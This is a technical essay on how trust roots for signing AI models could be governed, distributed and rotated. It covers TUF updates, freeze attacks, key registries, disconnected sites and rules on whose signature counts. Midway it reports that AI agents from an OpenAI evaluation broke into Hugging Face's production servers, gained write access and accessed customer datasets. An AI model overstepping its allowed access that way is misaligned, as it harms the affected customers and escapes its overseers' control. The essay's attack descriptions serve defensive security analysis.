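Some organisations don't use a threshold. In June 2026, a root run by Thomson Reuters (2026) had one person as the only authorised signer for both the root file and the list beneath it. That may be reasonable for internal use, since a company can reinstall a root on machines it manages, but it would be a poor arrangement for a root that people outside the company rely on.

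### Who could govern a root for models

Six kinds of organization could plausibly run a root for AI models. The table shows how each would probably work, based on how similar organizations behave elsewhere.

| Governing body | Who admits and expels signers | Who pays | Who may be shut out | Jurisdiction | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each publisher alone | The publisher, for its own teams | The publisher | Publishers that few verifiers know | The publisher's home country | None; a rejected publisher has to persuade each verifier |
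| Hub operator | The hub | The hub | Rivals and people with banned accounts | The hub's home country and its main markets | The hub's own staff, then the courts |
| Foundation | A steering committee, or the login providers it accepts | Member companies, partly in staff time | People without an accepted login | Where the foundation is registered | The committee or the login provider |
| Consortium with an admission list | A committee that applies published rules | Members and applicants | Small and anonymous publishers | The country whose law governs its contracts | The consortium's procedure, then the courts |
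| Browser and operating-system makers | Each maker's root programme | The makers, while certificate authorities pay for audits | Authorities that fail review, and their customers | Mostly the United States | The same maker |
| Governments | A regulator or the bodies it licenses | Taxpayers and licence holders | Foreign or politically unwelcome publishers | The state concerned | Administrative review and the courts |

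No one can expel a publisher that runs its own root, but the publisher has to persuade each verifier to trust that root. NVIDIA can do this, but an unknown laboratory probably can't, even if its model is good.

A foundation can avoid most admission decisions by working as Sigstore does. A login is enough to get a certificate, so no committee judges publishers. The login providers have the power to exclude people instead. If GitHub suspends a developer's account, the developer can't use it for new signatures and has to appeal to GitHub. American providers must also obey American sanctions, wherever their users live.

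The foundation still has internal politics. Sigstore's *Our foundations of trust* makes the five keyholders responsible for all policy changes, so any three can approve a change over the objections of the other two. A technical steering committee oversees the project under a public charter and publishes its minutes. Sigstore also reported to OpenSSF's technical advisory council four times between August 2022 and November 2023. This is more open than most companies are, but none of these measures gives an excluded signer a right to an independent hearing.

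Browser and operating-system makers already run root programmes for websites, and they have the staff to review certificate authorities and remove bad ones. Their software is also on almost every computer. But Apple, Google and Microsoft all release AI models, so if they ran root programmes for models, they would be setting terms for their competitors. Many models run on servers with no browser, where the people choosing the software may not want those companies' lists of trusted authorities.

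Governments can offer a legal right of appeal to a court, which the others mostly can't. They also have their own reasons to want control. In 2019, Kazakhstan told internet users to install a state root certificate that would have let the government read their encrypted web traffic, and the major browser makers blocked it. A state root for models could make an altered model look genuine, though it wouldn't expose anyone's traffic. American and Chinese publishers would each have good reason to distrust a root run by the other's government.

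### C2PA's admission list

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is a consortium that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021 to write a standard for signed records of how someone made or edited a photo, video or other media file. It runs a trust list of the certificate authorities that verifiers should accept for those records.

C2PA admits certificate authorities and products through a conformance programme that it opened in 2025. Certificate authorities apply to join the trust list and must follow C2PA's certificate policy. Makers of cameras and editing software apply separately. They submit evidence that their product follows the standard and protects its signing keys, and they sign a legal agreement. C2PA then adds the product to a public list, and an authority on the trust list can issue certificates for it. The programme grades products at two assurance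 levels by how well they resist tampering. It replaces an interim list that C2PA planned to freeze on 1 January 2026.

This arrangement spreads some of the power, because a camera maker that has a dispute with one certificate authority can use another. But its products still need C2PA's approval, and companies that help run C2PA, including Adobe and Google, also make products that need it.

A model consortium could copy C2PA's structure but would have to change the admission test. C2PA admits products, so a valid signature shows which camera or program produced a record but doesn't by itself identify the person using it. People who download models mainly want to know who published them, so the consortium would need evidence of each publisher's legal identity and control of an official account. It might also require well-protected keys, as C2PA does.

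Such checks might have stopped Open-OSS, the account that impersonated OpenAI, from getting a certificate, which Sigstore would have issued. But a student who releases a modified model under a pseudonym would struggle to pass them, and much open-model work comes from people like that. Screening also mostly protects people who accept any signer on the list.

### Hub control and NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

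A hub operator seems well suited to run a root because it already has accounts for the publishers, stores their files and can show the result of a check beside each model. But a hub may not stay independent. For example, NVIDIA confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face.

NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue and, according to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026), describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face. Its pending purchase of Hugging Face, which has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, is priced at $12.93 billion. If the purchase closes and Hugging Face later runs a root, NVIDIA, a major signer, will control the admission of its rivals.

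NVIDIA has promised that Hugging Face will remain open to the entire AI ecosystem, support open models from every builder, and let developers choose their models, software frameworks, cloud providers and chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports social media commenters' objection that NVIDIA could still make models run fastest on its own hardware. If Hugging Face ran a trust root, it could similarly keep all of these promises and still approve NVIDIA's signing identities in a day and a competitor's in a month. There is no evidence that NVIDIA plans to do this.

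The deal had not closed by mid-November. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) still gave the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date. In October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department had asked whether the purchase would let NVIDIA capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. NDTV's copy of the report, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, notes that such inquiries are not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to no action.

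Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had made the promises, resigned on 12 November. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) reports that the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive and that the board expected customer commitments to continue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company would keep fighting for open-source AI. The promises may well hold, but anyone who relied on them in September was relying partly on Huang, who was gone ten weeks later.

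Hugging Face's position had also changed quickly. In 2025 Delangue turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA, and he has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Gizmodo attributes the site's strength in open models to its neutrality, as company executives had in January 2026. But the owner of a neutral company can sell it within a year, and a root has to last for many years.

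The purchase could also make the hub safer. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) quotes an analyst who thinks Hugging Face probably needs more money to grow. The hub could also use more money for security after the July break-in, and NVIDIA has more experience signing models than most companies.

A threshold requiring three of five keys to change the root could limit the owner's power. If the hub held two keys and unrelated organisations held the other three, the hub couldn't change the root alone or block a change that the others agreed on. With three keys, it could do both. The outside keyholders would also need a real say over admissions, because a hub that decides daily who gets a certificate can favour its friends without changing the root.

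Publishers could also leave the hub. The Indian Express compares the purchase with OpenAI's decision to withdraw its models from Cursor, a coding tool, after SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company. A publisher that signs under an independent root can move its models to another hub and keep the same signatures, while one that depends on the hub's root may have to sign everything again and persuade its users to accept a new root.

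### One root or many

Most publishers would guard a root badly on their own, which is the best argument for central control. A shared root has the resources for five keyholders, hardware tokens, outside audits and on-call staff. Verifiers install it once, and a small laboratory gets the same protection as a large company. When the governors discover a fraudulent signer, they can remove it for everyone.

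Separate roots also take work to run. Writing on the website of Kyverno, a tool that enforces rules on software deployments, Petrov (2026) describes setting up a private version of Sigstore. Each system that checked signatures needed a file describing the private root, and each system that signed needed a second file as well. Copying these files to every system by hand and keeping them current was inconvenient enough that the project also needed an update service.

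The case for separate roots is that no single theft, court order or takeover can affect every model. Publishers in different countries don't have to accept one another's laws, and verifiers can set their own standards. A hospital might admit ten publishers after careful checks, while a hobbyist might admit thousands.

Dividing publishers among separate roots makes failures smaller but more frequent. Suppose 100 roots each cover 1% of publishers, and each has the 0.12% risk of a three-of-five group. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one root fails is about 11%, but each failure exposes only 1% of publishers. The average share exposed is still 0.12%, the same as under one central root.

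That result holds only if the small roots are as well guarded as the large one and each covers only its own publishers. If each relied on a single key with a 5% risk, the average exposure would be 5%, more than forty times higher. If verifiers accepted any of the 100 roots for any publisher, a thief could impersonate every publisher by breaking just one root. The 11% would then be the chance of a total failure, which is worse than having a single root.

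Sigstore already uses a partial compromise. Its March 2025 table gives npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a separate entry with its own online key. The five keyholders authorise that key only for npm's part of the list, so someone who stole it couldn't replace Fulcio's certificate. A shared root for models could delegate to hubs and large publishers in the same way. This would limit the damage from a stolen key, but the central keyholders could still withdraw a delegation. A publisher they shut out would then need verifiers able and willing to add another root.

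## Getting the root to the people who verify

A root protects only people who have an authentic copy of it, however well the keyholders guard it. That copy can come inside software the verifier already uses, or the verifier's organisation can install it. Verifiers can also look up publishers' keys in a central registry as they need them. Sigstore ships a built-in root and updates it with a procedure from The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software updates that can remain secure after some keys are stolen.

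### A root inside the software

Software makers have distributed roots with their products for decades. Kalu and Davis recount that Microsoft announced Authenticode, its system for signing programs, alongside Internet Explorer 3.0 in June 1996. Debian, a version of Linux, ships with keys for checking its package lists, and browsers come with roots for checking websites. For AI models, the root usually comes with the verification tool.

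Suppose the engineer wants to check a copy of Granite, which IBM signs through Sigstore. Her first verification has four steps:

1. She installs the model-signing tool from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The installation includes Sigstore's Python library, which contains a copy of Sigstore's root.
2. She downloads Granite and its signature file from any site that has them.
3. She runs the verification command with the account name and login provider that she expects IBM to have used.
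4. The tool uses the root to get the current list of Sigstore's certificates and keys. It then checks IBM's certificate, the log entry, the signature and the files.

The verifier never has to find a key for IBM. Sigstore presents this as a benefit to publishers, who don't have to distribute public keys.

But she does have to trust the source of the tool. Someone who replaced the package on PyPI could give her a false root, or a tool that approves every model. She could check the tool's own signature, but she would need another root for that, and so on until she reached something that came with her computer. The company that supplies her operating system can already change anything on the machine, so accepting a root from that company adds little risk.

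It is also hard to target one person with a false built-in root. Everyone who installs a given release should get the same file, so researchers can compare copies. A false root in the official release would be on thousands of machines, where any researcher might find it. An attacker who wanted to deceive only the engineer would have to give her an altered copy of the software.

Roots built into software are slow to change. Without an update procedure, the software maker can remove a bad authority only by issuing a new release, which neglected machines may never install. Adding a publisher is just as slow if the root lists each publisher's key. If the root names a certificate authority instead, a new publisher can get a certificate without any change to the verifier's software.

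### Looking up keys in a registry

With a key registry, publishers upload their public keys and verifiers download them. Suppose a publisher signs a model with PGP, the system GPG uses. The engineer's program reads the key's identifier from the signature, downloads that key from a key server, and uses it to check the model. If the key has the publisher's name on it, she may conclude that the publisher signed the model.

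That conclusion is only as reliable as the server's checks on uploads. If the server accepts any key under any name, an attacker can upload one labelled "OpenAI". A server that confirms email addresses is more reliable, and a model hub could be more reliable still because it has a record of which account uploaded both the key and the model. The engineer also needs to know that she is connected to the real server, and for that she normally relies on the website roots built into her software.

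A registry can also return different keys to different people. An intruder could send a false key to one hospital and the correct key to everyone else. The hospital's check would pass, and nobody else would see anything unusual. A public log of all the keys would help expose this, as long as clients accepted only keys in the log and publishers monitored it. Clients can also save the first key they receive and warn the user if it changes. That works if the first key was correct, but the same warning appears whenever a publisher replaces its key for a legitimate reason.

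Most of the best evidence on whether lookups work in practice comes from ordinary software. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) needed public keys to check signatures on Python and Java packages. Sonatype, the company behind the Java registry, recommended three key servers, and the researchers found five more through web searches. They tested all eight with about 3,800 keys, and only four worked reliably. MIT's well-known server often timed out.

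The researchers then queried the four working servers in turn and marked a key as missing if none had it. They couldn't tell whether the publisher had never uploaded a missing key or had put it on a server they didn't know about. An ordinary user who can't find a key faces the same uncertainty, and will be tempted to use the package anyway.

These were old, general-purpose servers, and a well-funded registry for AI models could be far more reliable. But it would still have to be reachable whenever someone needed a new key.

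Publishers could upload their public keys to Hugging Face, but the hub didn't expose those keys to anyone else. Schorlemmer and colleagues searched the public key servers but found few of the keys, so they had to measure signature quality using the verification results on Hugging Face's own web pages.

Hugging Face doesn't appear to have changed this. As of September 2026, Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* still told publishers to upload their keys to get a "Verified" badge on their changes, but it didn't explain how anyone else could download those keys. There may be an undocumented way to do it, but someone who relies on the guide can only see the badge and can't check the signature themselves.

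The badge shows that the hub checked a signature. It helps against an impostor who puts someone else's name on a change, which the underlying version-control system allows. But an intruder who controlled the hub could alter a model and display the badge anyway. The badge is also lost when someone copies the model to a mirror. Each badge covers only one set of changes, so a model can contain both signed and unsigned changes, as Schorlemmer and colleagues point out.

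Docker Hub, a registry for packaged software, made the registry approach more convenient. Publishers signed their packages, and a companion service called Notary stored and managed the cryptographic material. Docker's command-line tool could then check a signature without the user having to find a key, but users had to trust that nobody had compromised Notary.

### A root from the verifier's own organisation

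An organisation can choose its own root and install it on the machines it manages. For example, a hospital might want to use models from ten publishers. Its security team gets each publisher's key or expected identity and confirms it through a separate channel, such as a contract or a phone call to a known number. When a model arrives, the team checks the publisher's signature, tests the model and signs the approved copy with a key certified by the hospital's own authority. The hospital's device-management system has already put that authority's root certificate on every workstation.

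For the first verification on a workstation, the software then checks the hospital's signature against the hospital's root, which needs no outside connection. A successful check shows that the security team approved these files. It is only indirect evidence that IBM released them, so the team should keep IBM's original signature with the model for anyone who wants to check that signature again.

If vetting a publisher takes half a day of staff time, vetting ten will take one person a working week, and vetting a thousand will take about two years. Vetting every publisher is practical for a hospital, but not for a hobbyist who tries a new model every evening.

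A mistake or theft also does less damage, because a false root at one hospital doesn't affect other hospitals. But the hospital's administrators can replace the root without any outsider noticing. An attacker who takes over the device-management system can do the same, although that attacker could install malicious software directly instead of tampering with a model.

### How TUF replaces a root

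With TUF, the root can change without a new software release. The client ships with one version of the root file, which lists the keyholders' public keys and the number of signatures a change requires. It then downloads each later version in order and checks it against the one before.

Write Kₙ for the set of keys in version n, and tₙ for the number of signatures that version requires. A client that holds version n accepts a file as its successor only if:

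- the file's version number is exactly n + 1
- at least tₙ of the keys in Kₙ signed it
- at least tₙ₊₁ of the keys in Kₙ₊₁ signed it.

The old keyholders' signatures authorise the change. The new keyholders' signatures show that the new group has working keys, which prevents a mistake from locking everyone out. After accepting the file, the client requests the next version and repeats the process until there are no more.

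Suppose the engineer takes an old laptop out of a drawer. Its client has version 7 of the root, but the current version is 10. Each version needs signatures from three of the five keyholders, who are identified here by letters.

| Version | Keyholders | Signatures on this version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A, B, C, D, E | Already on the laptop |
| 8 | A, B, C, F, G | A, B, C |
| 9 | A, F, G, H, J | A, F, G |
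| 10 | F, G, H, J, K | F, G, H |

Version 10 has no keyholders in common with version 7, so if the client skipped the versions in between, it would have no basis for trusting any of the signatures on version 10.

The client therefore requests version 8 first. A, B and C signed it, and all three are keyholders in both version 7 and version 8, so their signatures satisfy both requirements. The client saves version 8, which adds F and G as keyholders. It can then accept version 9, which A, F and G signed and which adds H and J. Finally, it accepts version 10 because F, G and H, who signed it, are keyholders in both version 9 and version 10.

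The server that supplies these files can't forge one. If it sends a false version 8, the signatures won't match the keys on the laptop. The Update Framework requires the design to remain secure without an encrypted connection, so a client can get its updates from a mirror or a USB drive. But the server has to keep every old version. If someone deleted version 8, the laptop would be stuck at version 7 until its owner installed a newer client.

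Retired keys remain dangerous to clients that haven't updated. Suppose a thief steals the keys of B, C and D, who have all stepped down by version 10. The laptop still has version 7, so the thief can sign a false version 8 that lists only the thief's own keys, and the laptop will accept it. A client at version 10 would reject the false version because it accepts only a version 11 with enough signatures from F, G, H, J and K. Keyholders should therefore destroy their private keys when they step down, and software makers should put a recent root in each release.

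The root file also specifies which keys can sign TUF's other files, such as Sigstore's list of certificates and log keys. TUF forbids using online keys, the kind that automated systems use, for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. Two files keep the list current. In Nesbitt's description, the snapshot records which version is current, and the timestamp is a short-lived statement that the snapshot is fresh. Only the timestamp's key has to be online, though Sigstore has kept both the snapshot and timestamp keys online.

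Version numbers prevent an attacker from replacing a new list with an old one, provided the client checks them correctly. Cybersecurity Help's *Vulnerability identifier* describes an implementation of TUF in the Go programming language that checked them incorrectly for files other than the root, so a remote attacker could make clients install older software.

### Why the files expire

An attacker can hide an update without being able to forge one. Suppose a key on Sigstore's list leaks and the keyholders remove it. Someone who controls the engineer's mirror could keep sending her the old list, with its genuine signatures, so that her client keeps accepting the leaked key. This is called a freeze attack, and TUF limits it by putting an expiry date on every file.

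Suppose the events happen in this order, with a timestamp that lasts seven days:

- On 1 June, the service signs a timestamp that expires on 8 June.
- On 3 June, an attacker takes over the mirror and stops passing on new files.
- On 4 June, the keyholders remove the leaked key from the list.
- On 8 June, the timestamp expires, and the engineer's client reports an error.

She was exposed for four days after the keyholders acted. Without an expiry date, she could have been exposed indefinitely. The client's error shows that it can't get current information, but not what it missed, so the expiry date helps only if that error stops the verification. If someone has configured the system to carry on with expired files, the attack will keep working after they expire.

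Nesbitt's statement that a freeze attack stops working once the timestamp expires is true if the attacker controls only the mirror and withholds everything. An attacker who has also stolen the timestamp key can keep signing new timestamps for the old snapshot, so the freeze lasts until a file expires that the attacker can't re-sign. If the attacker has the snapshot key too, the freeze can last until the list or the root expires, which can be months away.

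A mirror can also withhold a new root while passing on fresh timestamps. If the new root keeps the same timestamp key, the client won't detect the problem until its old root expires. Sigstore's root had about five months left in the March 2025 status table, so short-lived timestamps don't prevent every long freeze. The client also needs an accurate clock, because expired files can look valid if the clock is behind.

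Expiry dates require the service to keep signing new timestamps, and if it stops for longer than a timestamp lasts, clients everywhere will stop verifying. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this mechanism, in its author's opinion, "by far the most controversial part of TUF", because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. A longer expiry would make outages less disruptive but give an attacker more time.

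Client software can also undermine the protection without any attacker. TUF's procedure is to look for a new root first. At one time, Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing software packages, instead used its saved files until the timestamp expired and only then looked for new ones. This avoided a network request at each verification, but a client could miss a change for days, which Sigstore's developers discussed as effectively a freeze attack.

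### Comparing the routes

The table compares the three routes with the TUF combination. "Built-in root" means one that changes only when the software does.

| | Built-in root | Key registry | Organisation's own root | Built-in root with TUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could substitute a key unnoticed | The software maker or distributor, though people can compare copies | The registry or an intruder, even for a single user | The organisation's administrators | Enough keyholders acting together, or whoever supplies the first copy, though people can compare both |
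| Behaviour offline | Works | Works only with saved keys | Works | Works until the files expire |
| Speed of change | Slow, and never on neglected machines | Immediate for new lookups, slower for saved keys | As fast as administrators can reach the machines | The next refresh after the keyholders sign |
| Cost of adding a publisher | A new release if the root lists publishers, or nothing if it names an authority | One upload | Staff time for each publisher | A new signed list if it names publishers, or nothing if it names an authority |
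| Reach of a compromise | Everyone who installs the affected release | Everyone who looks up a key while it lasts | One organisation | Every client that accepts the false update |

A registry's main advantages are that a publisher can join with one upload and replace a key immediately, but an intruder can replace a key just as quickly. With TUF, clients accept a new key only with signatures from several people. An intruder on the server has to get those signatures, but legitimate changes are also delayed until those people can be reached.

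A hub can store certificates, signatures and even root updates, as long as clients check them against a root that came from somewhere else. The hub can still withhold a file or serve an old one, but it can't forge a publisher's signature. The engineer checked Granite this way, so she could have downloaded both the model and its signature from Hugging Face without relying on it for the root.

The organisation's own root makes most sense when there are few publishers and a mistake would be serious. It can also supplement a public root. For example, the hospital's security team might use Sigstore's root to check incoming models and the hospital's own root to check everything that reaches a workstation.

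### Does a secure hub make an independent root unnecessary?

Some people doubt that signing is worth the effort when registries are getting more secure. Hubs can require strong logins, restrict who may upload, and keep audit logs. These measures protect everyone who downloads directly, including the many who will never install a root or run a verification command. A hub also has to secure its systems only once, while signing requires work from both publishers and users.

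Kalu and Davis accept part of this argument. They agree that signatures can be redundant when a user downloads directly from a well-secured registry, because the registry has checked the publisher and protected the file. Their objection is that the registry's protection doesn't travel with the file. They give several examples of where it can go next:

- **Mirrors.** A mirror may hold an old or altered copy, and the hub's audit log won't show what happened there.
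- **Corporate proxies.** Someone who can change the copies on a company's internal server can affect the whole company.
- **Re-hosting.** A developer may put a model inside a larger product, so its users never deal with the hub.
- **Air-gapped transfer.** A machine on an isolated network can't ask the hub whether a file is genuine.

Kalu and Davis rate the need for signing by the number of parties involved. They consider signing optional at most when a publisher gives a file directly to a user it already knows. With a central registry, signing ranges from optional to important, and with a mirror or proxy it is important. They add that signatures are useful for checking an archived file years later, since the registry may have changed by then.

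Some of this follows from their assumption that mirrors, caches and isolated networks can't be fully trusted. They don't measure how often any of these serve altered files. The assumption seems fair for a public mirror run by strangers, but it is less obvious for a company's own proxy, which might be as well protected as the machines that use it.

The argument about mirrors also doesn't quite establish the need for an independent root. A hub could sign every model with its own key, and that signature would survive a mirror, a proxy or a USB drive just as well as the publisher's. Schorlemmer and colleagues describe npm, the JavaScript registry, as working this way. Its users can detect changes made after the registry signs, but not changes made inside the registry beforehand. Mirrors are therefore a good reason to have some kind of signature, but the reason to have publishers' signatures under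 a root the hub doesn't control is that the hub itself might fail.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a useful test of that possibility. AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation reached the hub's production servers, according to OpenAI's technical report as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that the agents also gained some permission to write data. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it had shipped, but Dubach stresses that this does not mean the agents were unable to make one.

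The first-hand reports contain no indication that the agents altered any model files. As of 16 July, Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with public models. In a later summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company went further, stating that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that the attack affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, packages or Spaces (applications the hub runs for its users).

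These findings come from Hugging Face's own investigation, with help from outside forensic specialists. We have no particular reason to doubt them, and they are somewhat reassuring about the hub's defences. But users had to wait for them. According to Dubach's timeline, the agents were inside the hub's production systems from 11 to 13 July. Someone who downloaded a model on 12 July waited four days for the first disclosure and fifteen for the detailed account. If the publisher had signed the model under an independent root, that person could have checked it the same day.

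A key registry run by the hub might not have helped, because an intruder with enough access could replace both a model and its publisher's key, and the new signature would verify. These reports give no evidence that the agents tried this or had the access to do it. Still, after the breach, it is hard to argue that the hub is secure enough for users to ignore the possibility.

### Private and disconnected sites

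A company can run a private Sigstore instance with its own certificate authority, log, login provider and root. This lets it use keyless signing without putting its employees' names and release dates in a public log, or sign models on a network with no outside connection.

The model-signing tool uses the public Sigstore service unless the user chooses another. To choose a private one, the user adds the `--trust_config` option and the name of a configuration file when signing and again when verifying. According to Sigstore's instructions for version 1.1.1, this file should contain:

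- a signed trust root for the private instance
- the addresses of its certificate authority and its logs
- any public keys that verification requires.

When verifying a model, the user must still give the signer's expected account name and login provider, because the configuration file specifies which authority to trust but not which of its users should have signed the model. Administrators may also come across a `trust-instance` command for enrolling a client with a private instance. The instructions for version 1.1.1 don't include it, so administrators should check whether their version has it before writing a procedure that uses it.

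A small site may not need any of this. Running a private instance means maintaining several services, and a site with one team of signers could use an ordinary key pair instead. The tool's `verify key` command takes a public key file and needs no trust configuration or login provider.

To use publicly signed models on a disconnected network, a site has to bring in the root as well as the model. A reasonable procedure is:

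1. On a connected machine, install the verification tool and check its root against a copy from an independent source.
2. Let the tool fetch any newer root versions and the current list of keys, and make sure that none of the final files has expired.
3. Save the resulting trust configuration.
4. Download the model and verify its signature.
5. Copy the tool, configuration, model and signature to a removable drive, and send their digests separately.
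6. Inside the isolated network, have a second person compare the digests before installing anything, then verify the model again.

Checking the model on both sides makes problems easier to locate. If it passes outside but fails inside, the files or the configuration probably changed on the way.

For later root updates, the site can either replace the whole configuration file, comparing digests again each time, or run a TUF client inside and bring in the new root files for it to check. With a TUF client, the drive must contain every root version after the client's current one, so a client at version 7 needs versions 8, 9 and 10 to get to version 10. Someone who tampers with the drive can't forge these updates without enough of the keyholders' keys, but could leave some out.

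Expiry dates cause problems on a disconnected network. If a drive arrives once a month and the timestamp lasts seven days, the client will have expired files for about three weeks out of every four. The site can avoid this by using the fixed configuration file and deciding how often to replace it. Or it can run its own TUF service inside the network, with a local key that signs fresh timestamps. Clients can then check that they have the latest files on the internal server, but not whether those match the latest files outside.

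Either way, the site learns late that a key should no longer be trusted. If it receives a drive on the first of each month and Sigstore removes a key from its list on 2 June, the site will keep trusting that key until 1 July. It therefore needs a way to receive urgent deliveries and someone on the connected side to watch for announcements.

The first root needs the most care because no earlier root exists to check it against. Suppose a company has 500 machines that each download their first root from the private Sigstore server at startup. An attacker who controls the server during any of these downloads can supply a root that lists the attacker's keys. The affected machine will then accept the attacker's later updates, since they have the right signatures, and reject the genuine ones. TUF can't correct this because every check it makes starts from the false root. An encrypted connection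 would stop an attacker who tampers with the network, but not one who has taken over the server.

It is safer to download the root once, check it and include it in the standard software image for all 500 machines. An administrator can check the root by calculating its SHA-256 digest and comparing it with the one a keyholder reads out over the phone. For the public Sigstore root, the administrator can compare copies from separate sources, such as an operating-system package and the project's own repository. The sources need to be separate because an attacker who controls a server can send the same false root with every download.

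## Deciding whose signature counts for which model

Even with an authentic root, the engineer needs a rule that specifies who should have signed each model. Open-OSS, which impersonated OpenAI, could have got a valid certificate under Sigstore's root, for example.

### A rule in full

Suppose a fictional company, Northlake, signs its translation model through Sigstore. A complete rule for that model has four fields:

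| Field | Required value | What an attacker can do if the rule omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | `northlake/translate-8b` | Substitute another model that Northlake signed |
| Version | 2.1 | Substitute an older signed release |
| Signer identity | `releases@northlake.example` | Sign a doctored model with the attacker's own account |
| Login provider | Google | Use a matching account name from another provider |

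The verifier accepts the files only if the signature and chain are valid, the digests match, and the signed evidence agrees with all four fields.

The login provider matters because the accounts "northlake" on GitHub and "northlake" on GitLab can belong to different people. To impersonate a signer identified by an email address, an attacker would have to trick or break into a provider that Sigstore accepts. If the rule specifies Google, breaking into another provider doesn't help.

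A verification rule also needs to check the model's name, which is easier to forget than the signer. Northlake's researchers might train a model to write insecure code for a safety experiment and sign it with the company's usual account. Someone who controls the storage could then replace the translator's files with these, and they would pass any rule that checked only the signer. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes this substitution and the replay of an older signed version. Its proposed policy for KServe, an open-source platform for running models, therefore checks the model's name and, where available, its version.

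Requiring an exact version number prevents replay, but it blocks every new release until someone updates the rule. A minimum version, such as "2.1 or later", allows new releases, but if Northlake fixes a serious flaw in 2.2, an attacker can keep supplying 2.1. Kliukovkin lists the need for freshness as an open question. A publisher could deliver a signed list of current versions through TUF, whose expiry dates limit how long an attacker can hide an update.

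The publisher has to include the name and version in what it signs, because anyone can rename a folder. Sigstore's command for verifying models takes the signer and login provider but not the name or version, so an organisation has to check those separately. Python packages are further along. Willison, a developer, published the attestation for an alpha release of his `llm` package on PyPI. It listed the GitHub repository and workflow that published the release, a filename containing the version, the file's digest and the log entry.

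Another option is to check a release's signature once and record its exact digest. The digest identifies both the model and the version, since no other release will match it. This suits a model that rarely changes, but someone has to check the signature and record a new digest for every update.

If an automated pipeline signs the model, the signer field needs more than an account name. On 1 June 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of 32 of Red Hat's npm packages within 72 seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that npm's rule specified a workflow filename but accepted it from any branch of the repository. The attacker used a throwaway branch and never touched the protected one. The attestations recorded that branch accurately, but nobody compared it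 with Red Hat's usual release branch.

### Where the rule comes from

The easiest rule to obtain is one based on the hub's own naming. If a model's path begins with "northlake", the signer must be the owner of the northlake account. Users have nothing to set up, but they depend on the hub to keep each name with the same owner.

In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that Hugging Face let anyone register the name of a deleted account. They looked for models in Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. They picked one such model from each platform, registered its author's name on Hugging Face, and uploaded a replacement with code that connected to their own server. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines running them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred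 to models with reusable names.

Transferred models are riskier because nobody notices a problem. After a transfer, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. If the old owner deletes its account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect stops and the same programs load the attacker's model. Google began scanning daily for models with missing authors after Saraf and Balassiano reported the issue in February 2025, but the pair still considered the general risk unsolved that September.

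Signing would not have helped if users accepted signatures from whoever currently owned the hub account. A rule requiring the original publisher's email address and login provider would have rejected the replacements.

A publisher can post that rule on its own website, where an intruder at the hub can't change it. But the user has to find the right site, and the publisher has to keep the domain. In May 2022, according to bernat.tech's *Defense in Depth*, attackers took over the Python package `ctx` by registering its maintainer's expired email domain. They published a version that stole passwords and other secrets, and users downloaded it about 2,000 times a day for roughly ten days. The same attack could defeat a signing rule based on an email address if the domain's new owner can get a login for that address.

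A deploying organisation can keep its own list, as the hospital with ten publishers did, and add details such as the permitted branch. But the list goes out of date. When Northlake moves to a new signing account, its genuine releases will fail verification until someone edits the entry, and staff in a hurry may be tempted to accept any signer instead.

Software can also remember the first signer it sees, by storing the signer's key or, with keyless signing, the signer's account and provider. This works well for software that people update every week, but less well for models, because many people download a model only once and have no later signer to compare. Remembering the signer for each publisher instead of each model would help, but the first download from each publisher would still have no protection.

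The remaining option is to delegate signing authority from the root. A TUF list can specify that only a certain identity may sign models whose names begin with `northlake/`. Users get the rule and any updates to it with the root. But the people who run the root then have to decide who owns every name, including names that two companies claim. Any mistake they make affects everyone who uses the root.

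An organisation that runs a few important models seems best served by keeping its own list of whose signature counts for each model, with entries taken from publishers' websites and confirmed separately. Few hobbyists will maintain such a list, so they need delegation, or a hub that never gives an old name to a new owner.

### The npm naming flaw

In October 2026, a software case showed how much damage reusable names can cause even when every signature is valid. npm's trusted publishing lets a maintainer choose which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed token, which npm exchanges for a credential that expires within minutes. Packages published this way have attestations by default, which GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) describes as cryptographic proof of a package's source and build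 environment.

npm recorded the repository by name. GitHub also gives every repository and owner a permanent number, and its tokens included both numbers, but npm didn't check them, as Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* explains. The attack had four steps:

1. A maintainer renames, transfers or deletes the repository, which frees its old name.
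2. The attacker creates a repository with that name.
3. The attacker adds a workflow file with the filename that npm expects.
4. The workflow runs, and npm lets it publish a new version of the maintainer's package.

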